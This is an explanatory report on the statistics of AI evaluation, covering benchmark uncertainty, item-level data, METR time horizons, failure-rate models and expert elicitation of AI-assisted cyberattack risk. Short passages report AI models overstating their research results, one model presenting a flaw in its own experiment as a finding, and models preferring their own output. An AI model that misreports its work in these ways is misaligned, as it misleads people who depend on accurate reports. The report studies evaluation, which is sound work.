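In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each task in a test of 100 programming tasks built by the company Toptal. The 95% intervals they report are ±0.4 to ±1.9 points when allowing only for differences between runs, and ±3.3 to ±5.5 points when allowing for the choice of tasks. A leaderboard that gave only the narrower intervals would make its ranking look much more certain than it is.

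Wang found that prediction noise usually outweighs data noise when researchers compare two models on the same questions. This is consistent with the Toptal result. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the effect of question choice cancels out in a comparison. Vrdoljak and colleagues had also reduced prediction noise by averaging over five runs.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises NIST AI 800-3, a report on how to calculate the two kinds of uncertainty. The report compares the usual standard error with two other methods, using results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). One method accounts for repeated attempts at each item, and the other fits a statistical model to all the results together.

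On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods produced similar scores but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions on the test, the usual formula's intervals were too wide because they included uncertainty about the choice of questions. For generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions outside the test, the formula's intervals were valid but wider than necessary. Accounting for repeated attempts narrowed them, and the statistical model narrowed them further.

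The statistical model is a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a system answers a question correctly satisfies:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

If a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of success. The method gives narrower intervals but relies on more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and NIST notes that the checks may reveal faults in a benchmark.

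The difficulty estimates also show that evaluators can't rely on people to judge which items are hard. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models, but chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. An evaluator who grouped results by the writers' labels might therefore report similar success rates for "easy" and "hard" questions and miss the models' weakness in chemistry.

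The method can also distinguish recurring failures from intermittent ones. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Scores varied more between questions on the table task than on the logic task, but results on any one question were more consistent. After a failure, a second attempt is therefore more likely to succeed on a logic question than on a table question.

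### Publishing results item by item

Outsiders can do these analyses only if they have the results for each item. Burnell and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), the source of that figure, surveyed 400 papers from two conference series, so the finding predates today's chatbots. None of the papers documented all the details covered by the survey, and on average they included only 20% to 30% of those in each category.

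Burnell and colleagues explain that researchers have little incentive to clean, document and maintain such data. Many also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish further findings before they do. Burnell and colleagues suggest that funders and journals could require or encourage researchers to release their results, and that researchers should get credit when others use their data. They concede that privacy or practical problems sometimes prevent researchers from releasing results.

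Item-by-item results also make it easier to tell whether one model is better than another or only scored higher by chance. Wang calculates that if two models score about 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, their published averages have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different at the usual 5% level. If researchers can compare the models problem by problem, a difference of about eight points is enough. If they also average over many attempts, two to four points may be enough.

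Averages can also make two very different models look alike. On the Toptal test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. But their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. Astra was more consistent, getting full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. But Opus got full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A programmer who can check several attempts might therefore prefer Opus, while one who needs the first attempt to work might prefer Astra.

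Evaluators should also report the runs they leave out. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that reached the limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times with Opus but not with Astra. Counting those runs as zeros would have lowered Opus's score by roughly three points and erased nearly all of its lead. Leaving them out is defensible, since the agent might have finished with a higher limit. Because the paper gives the numbers, readers can judge how much the exclusions matter.

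As of 2026, most AI evaluations still don't publish results for each test item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) that doing so should become the default. To show that this is feasible, they built an archive, OpenEval, which now holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record can include the exact input, the model's settings, its response and the score.

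Some of this data comes from HELM, a set of language-model tests that Burnell and colleagues had already praised for publishing results item by item. OpenEval's main contribution is to put data from different sources into one format, so that research groups do not each have to repeat that work. Coverage varies from 11 to 252 models per dataset.

Jiang and colleagues use the archive to look for bad items. For each of 567 MMLU questions, they calculated the correlation between 66 models' results on that question and their scores on all the others. The correlation for one question was 0.84, so models that did well overall usually got it right. For some others it was close to zero or negative, which can be a sign of an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. Such a question may also be sound and test an unusual skill, so somebody still has to read it. But reviewers can start with the questions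 that have the lowest correlations, which could spare them much of the kind of work that went into OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

The archive also raised doubts about a test of simple deduction from bAbI, a set of basic reasoning tasks. In a typical item, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped the items by how different models did on them, and the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. This suggests that the scores partly reflect which animals each model tends to name, which the average score could not have shown.

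Other researchers can use such data to try breakdowns the original evaluators did not think of. On MMLU-Pro, models seemed to differ mainly in how well they handled certain kinds of reasoning, such as calculating in several steps or recalling facts, rather than in how well they handled school subjects. GPT-5 suggested the labels for these kinds and people revised them, so the result is tentative. If it is right, the usual table of results by subject could miss a model's main weakness. Jiang and colleagues caution that many models share training data or descend from one another, so results from 66 models are not 66 independent pieces of evidence.

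Official guidance now also covers reporting. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a separate NIST draft on benchmarks, in which the last stage of testing is to analyse and report results. The draft's practices are voluntary, so companies can still publish only an average score.

### Openness and leaked items

The main objection to publishing benchmark items is that models may then train on them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy also causes problems, because developers cannot filter a benchmark out of their training data if they do not know what is in it, and outsiders cannot investigate a suspicious score without seeing the model's responses.

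This helps developers who want to keep test items out of training, but it doesn't stop others from training on them. Even careful developers may miss reworded copies of an item on other websites. Publishing only the responses also carries some risk, because a correct response gives away the answer.

Jiang and colleagues suggest three safeguards: publishing only some of the test items, giving access only to registered researchers, and releasing the items only after an evaluation is over. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well such safeguards work in the long run.

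Toptal released 24 of its 100 tasks, with the graders and results, and kept the other 76 hidden. Readers can inspect the 24 to see how the test works. If the two sets are equally hard, a later model that does much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones may have trained on the public ones. But 24 tasks are too few to detect a small advantage from such training. If the model's results varied as much as those of Claude Opus 5.5, the gap would have to be about 11 points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

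Evaluators could also publish the labels and scores for each hidden item without its text or the responses. Readers could then calculate the 96% and 36% in the earlier example, or compare two models item by item. But they could not check whether the questions are clear or the answer key is right, so evaluators would also need to let independent reviewers read the hidden items.

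## Predicting success on a new task and checking it against real work

Suppose a shop has an agent's results on 100 test requests and wants to know the chance that the agent will handle request 101. If the new request is much like the others, the agent's success rate on the test is a reasonable estimate. If it is harder or easier, the shop needs to know by how much. Most methods for predicting success from test results therefore estimate the system's ability and the task's difficulty. They differ mainly in how they estimate the difficulty of a task the system has not tried.

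### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for analysing exams. It treats each answer as partly a matter of chance. In a common version, the chance *p* that a system gets an item right is:

*p* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is the item's slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When the slope is 1, the formula is equivalent to the simple version of NIST's statistical model.

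With that slope, the chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. A steeper slope makes the change from likely failure to likely success more abrupt.

Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties together, from a table of which models got which items right. Suppose 50 models have attempted every item in a benchmark and a new model attempts only some of the items. If the new model gets about half of the items of difficulty 2 right, its ability is about 2. It then has about an 18% chance of getting an item of difficulty 3.5 right, even if only the other models have tried that item.

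This works only if a single number describes each system's ability reasonably well. It also doesn't help with a completely new task, because nobody knows the task's difficulty until some systems have attempted it.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Models released years apart have rarely taken the same benchmarks, since old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues get around this by applying the logistic formula to whole benchmarks:

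score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The dataset contains 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks have no published item-by-item results.

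On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, has a capability of 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 1, the formula gives a score of 50% for GPT-5 and 26% for GPT-4. If the slope were 4, GPT-5 would still score 50%, but GPT-4 would score only about 1%. The same difference in capability can therefore produce a much larger gap in scores on one benchmark than on another.

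The formula reproduces most scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its average *R*² (the share of variation it explains) was 0.71, and for those with more than 40 it was 0.81. But these scores were also used to fit the formula, so this is not a test on unseen results.

A harder check was to predict the length of software tasks that each model could complete, as measured by the research nonprofit METR. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. They report an *R*² of 0.85 for their combined score, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative *R*², so its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Combining benchmarks evidently helps, but this check tested predictions of a summary of each model's results, not of its success on a particular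 task.

A single overall score also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. When the index uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable leads by 167 to 164. A company that chose a programming model by the overall score would therefore pick the one that scores lower on software engineering.

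Developers can also forecast a model's strength before it takes any benchmark. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how far off its predictions are. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for things like solving problems and writing working code.

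This stage can matter a lot. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's post, reports that GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index called AECI. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points lower. Someone who predicted success from loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

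METR estimates a task's difficulty from how long it takes people, which evaluators can measure before any AI system attempts the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four file names, takes people about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules worked out from examples, takes just under an hour. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours.

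Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the average time of those who succeeded. It then ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted this curve to the results:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and *β* controls how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance.

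OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, which for o3 would mean roughly 18 to 28 minutes. Both figures refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. A model with a two-hour horizon may spend only ten minutes on a two-hour task, whether it succeeds or fails.

Horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and a doubling time of about seven months from then until early 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

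The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar problem in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have trained for them, even unintentionally.

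In November 2026, METR published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

The human times are uncertain too. People usually made about four attempts at each task, and for 29% of the tasks METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. In a research note, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the times could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it can't rule out that the horizons would stay the same.

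In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried other corrections. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could actually be about 5 hours or about 28. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than any one model's horizon.

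### How well human time predicts success

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested predictions on tasks that were not used to fit the statistical model. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They kept each family in a single group because results on one version of a task would make results on another version too easy to predict.

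One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks. A forecast of 80% for every task gets a Brier score of 0.16, a forecast of 95% gets about 0.18, and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25. Both overconfidence and excessive caution make the score worse.

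METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted better than a version of METR's on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the method made less difference for the newest models.

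They add that nobody knows whether the relationship will stay roughly linear for longer tasks. Reaching a one-month horizon might be a huge advance, or month-long tasks might be hardly any harder than week-long ones.

The time a task takes people is a much worse guide to a model's success outside software. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because models interpret images poorly. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Within software, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, although expensive jobs presumably take people longer.

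*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method for describing in detail what a task demands. A language model rates each item on 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. The researchers then measure how an AI system's success falls as each demand rises, which gives a profile of the system's abilities. A request from a confused customer might need little arithmetic but a lot of insight into what the customer wants, so an agent that is strong only in arithmetic would have a low predicted chance of success.

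Unlike ordinary item response theory, ADeLe can rate a new task before any system has tried it. In a study of 15 language models and 63 tasks, it predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the text of each item. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks missing from the data used to build the predictor. The study used only existing benchmark items, so it does not show that the method can predict success on a job that takes an agent several hours.

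### Steps and mistakes

A 50% horizon gives the chance of success only for tasks of one length. Estimating the chance for another length requires knowing how it falls as tasks get longer.

If a task has 20 steps, the agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For an 80% chance on the whole task, it would need to get each step right 98.9% of the time. If the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, 2.5% of steps stay wrong, and its chance on the whole task rises from 36% to 60%.

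Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow this pattern. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of the time a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

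In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also implies that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and that its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could complete only tasks of about ten minutes or less with 99% reliability.

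Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number for each agent instead of two. He judged this from charts of existing data, without a formal comparison or a test on new tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was about 0.25 times the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise.

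The next table shows how much the choice of curve matters. The logistic slopes use base-2 logarithms, so each doubling of task length lowers the number inside σ by the slope. A slope of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues found.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 1 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
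|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| One quarter | 84% | 88% | 77% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three times | 12.5% | 17% | 28% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |

For a task ten times as long as the horizon, an AI's chance of success could be one in a thousand or about one in eight. Either is too low for someone who wants a dependable assistant, but the difference matters very much to someone worried about a rare but disastrous success.

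Ord later withdrew the hypothesis. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". More flexible curves had fitted the data better and seemed to show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task.

Zhao objects that the success curve cannot show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose agents have a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. Their average success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, it would have dropped from 45% to 20%. The hazard therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant on each task, because nearly all the successes on one-hour tasks already come from the easier half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to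 the original paper.

### Repeated attempts

Running an agent several times on the same task can distinguish between these explanations. It also helps people who can make more than one attempt estimate how much retrying would improve their chances. An agent that averages 50% has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts if each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, but its chance is still 50% if it always completes the same half of the tasks.

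METR's data lie between these extremes. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, each with the chance of success given by the fitted curve, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. An extra attempt therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests. It helps even less when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, unlike on HumanEval.

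Zhao uses repeated runs to study how the risk of failure changes during a task. If that risk is constant, an agent should have a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four on tasks four times shorter than its ordinary horizon, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao cites another analysis of METR's runs, which found that such tasks were only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. On the simplest reading, the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, the opposite of what Ord concluded in 2026.

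But this reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao found evidence against that. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao gave a model the same problem in a short version and in one with twice as many steps. Each time, the models did worse on the same opening steps when those steps were part of the longer version. The longer lists of information in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause.

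The problems were artificial, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary work. Still, a manager who tests an agent on ten short jobs and multiplies the success rates may overestimate its chance of completing one long job made up of all ten.

### Comparing predictions with real work

A method that predicts success on other test tasks may still predict success at real work poorly. Kwa and colleagues tested AI agents on a small set of changes that METR needed in its own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did worse than the staff's times predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times predicted. An hour on METR's scale may therefore correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of work for an employee who knows the project.

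Automatic tests also accept work that an employer would reject. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. If an agent passes the tests on 80% of problems and maintainers accept half of those solutions, its work has a 40% chance of being used.

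Two models with similar benchmark results can perform quite differently on real work. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, 17 points lower than Fable. On research tasks, the six models tested tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

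An average score of 82% doesn't mean a model has an 82% chance of doing a task properly, because Epoch scores each piece of work by the share of criteria it meets. If a task had ten criteria and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that the leading models met 65% of the criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

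The criteria a model misses may also be the most important ones. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them so little output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone would have had to notice the mistake before using any of the results.

Another realistic test gives a different ranking from Epoch's. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering. The two results don't contradict each other, because Epoch's tasks come from a single research organisation. An employer in another field cannot safely rely on either ranking without trying the models on some of its own tasks.

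Success at research is particularly hard to predict. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) gave models the more open task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

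METR's November update also includes work that calls for judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some forecasters estimate the horizons of new models from their scores on Epoch's index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the estimated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

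This is one commentator's calculation, and some of the gap has causes other than the tests. The forecasters extended METR's scale well beyond the tasks that METR had measured. The companies' figures may also reflect how long the work takes employees who know the code, which could account for a factor of 5 to 18 if knowing the code makes as much difference as it did at METR. But even after dividing by 18, the estimates would be about twice as long as the companies' figures.

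### Where scores were a good guide, or too low

Some evidence suggests that trends in test scores carry over to less tidy work. Kwa and colleagues rated many of their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. A forecaster could therefore predict how quickly models are improving even while misjudging what a model can do today.

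Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding ability and for AI's impact on software engineering. It reports that most people its author meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now write code entirely through AI systems. These people are unusually keen to adopt AI, so their habits are weak evidence about other programmers. But scores on programming benchmarks rose over the same period, as we would expect if the benchmarks measure something useful.

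The same newsletter gives Claude Mythos Preview's score as 93.9%, or about 30 failures on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The model must therefore have passed at least 50 of the 82 problems that OpenAI had found seriously flawed. Its score probably reflects some memory of the original fixes as well as skill, so the last few points are a poor measure of progress, though the earlier gains are still valid.

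Forecasts from test results have also been too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that extending the trend as of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because developers then introduced reasoning models. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, for a model released two and a half months after the previous leader. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The interval is too wide to show exactly how fast progress had been, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that forecasts from benchmarks are always too high.

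Results from real work can also give too low an estimate. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would, but did not meet the standard for employees. An organisation that would otherwise hire a contractor could already use the models for that job.

Epoch's October average also excludes a simple chart-making task. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step of its work. If evaluators keep removing the tasks that AI has learned to do, the average can stay at 65% while AI takes over more and more of the job.

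## Estimating the chance that an AI-assisted attack succeeds

A shop can check a prediction about its refund agent against real refunds, but researchers cannot give criminals an AI system, let them attack a hundred companies and count the successes. They have to use test results and judgement to estimate the chance that such an attack succeeds. Goldstein saw no obvious way to turn a benchmark score into that probability. SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried showing experts what a model can do on a benchmark and asking them directly for the probability.

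### Asking experts for a number

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of an imagined attack on one of the largest US companies. A criminal group sends carefully targeted fake emails to get into the company's systems, installs malicious software, gains administrator rights, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The pilot covered only one stage of the attack, estimating the chance that the group manages to develop and deploy the software once the emails have worked.

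The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Each task comes with the time the fastest human team needed, which is a rough measure of its difficulty. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they asked the experts how likely the group would be to succeed if it were the hardest task the group's AI model could solve. They also told the experts that a group without AI had a 25% chance, an estimate by professional forecasters in another study.

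The experts met online for two hours and worked in two separate groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate. From the results, Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the criminals' chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

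Such a model was hypothetical in March 2025 but now exists. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench, meaning it scores about as high as the test allows.

The table shows the averages of five experts' final estimates. SaferAI invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but only seven answered for every task, and Murray and colleagues then excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The paper's appendix lists each of the five experts' final estimates on all five tasks.

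| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model can solve | First group (three experts) | Second group (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| About 2 hours | 39% | 30% |
| About 4 hours | 58% | 33% |
| 5½ hours | 72% | 38% |

On the last task, the average of the five final estimates is 58%, but no expert's final estimate lay between 38% and 70%. The experts in each group had also heard one another's reasons before they revised their numbers, so the five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

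The first group reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. The second group thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malicious software has to deal with many connected problems at once. They also thought that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. The two groups agreed about what the model could do on Cybench but disagreed about Cybench's predictive validity, so more Cybench results would not settle the question. Murray and colleagues recommend studies that compare how people do with and without a model's help, which would leave experts less to guess.

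Some of the disagreement came from the question itself. It did not specify how well the company defends itself, how long the criminals have, or whether the model solves the task every time or only once, so the experts made different assumptions. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The experts never saw the four Cybench tasks that took people longest, so even the top estimates are not strictly about a model that can solve every Cybench task.

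### Multiplying the stages

In December 2025, SaferAI went from one stage to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present risk models for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected damage in a year:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

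The chance of success is itself a product. Murray and colleagues divide each attack into stages from MITRE's list, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving through the network, and assume that an attacker has to complete all of them:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ

Here *p*₂ is the chance that an attacker who has completed the first stage completes the second, and so on. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, so that an attacker has a 90% chance at each of two stages, and the other half have strong defences, with a 10% chance at each. Averaged over all companies, the chance of completing both stages is 41%. The attacker has a 50% chance at the first stage, and one who gets through it has probably found a weak company, so the chance at the second rises to 82%. Multiplying the average chances at each stage, 50% and 50%, would give only 25%, because the second figure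 doesn't take into account that the attacker completed the first stage.

Small errors also add up. The next table uses invented numbers for an attack in which every stage has the same chance.

| Chance at each stage | Five stages | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24% | 6% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 85% | 44% | 20% |

If the true chance of success at each stage is 80% and an expert's estimate is five points too high or too low at every stage, the estimate for a ten-stage attack could be anywhere from 6% to 20%. Errors in different directions partly cancel out. But an expert who overestimates AI, or the company's defences, will probably err in the same direction at every stage, as the split in the pilot suggests.

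Multiplying the chances of each stage also makes the weakest stage very important. If an attacker has a 95% chance at each of four stages and a 10% chance at a fifth, the whole attack has about an 8% chance. An AI that made success certain at the first four stages would raise this only to 10%, but one that raised the fifth from 10% to 20% would double it. In the pilot's scenario, if nothing else changed, raising one stage from 25% to 30–35% would multiply the chance of the whole attack by 1.2 to 1.4. Raising it to 40–65% would multiply that chance by 1.6 to 2.6.

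The risk models use benchmark results much as the pilot did. For most factors, including the number of attackers and the damage, experts estimate a value for each of several levels of AI capability. An AI's level depends on the hardest task it can solve on either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Some of the attacks include stages that depend on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. The experts had to extrapolate from technical tasks for those stages, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

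A single risk model can need 50 estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part, so they used human experts only for the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates in the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, where both kinds of estimate exist, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates gave a much larger increase in total risk, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. Total risk is the product of the probabilities and quantities, so agreement on the probabilities alone does little to make the totals agree.

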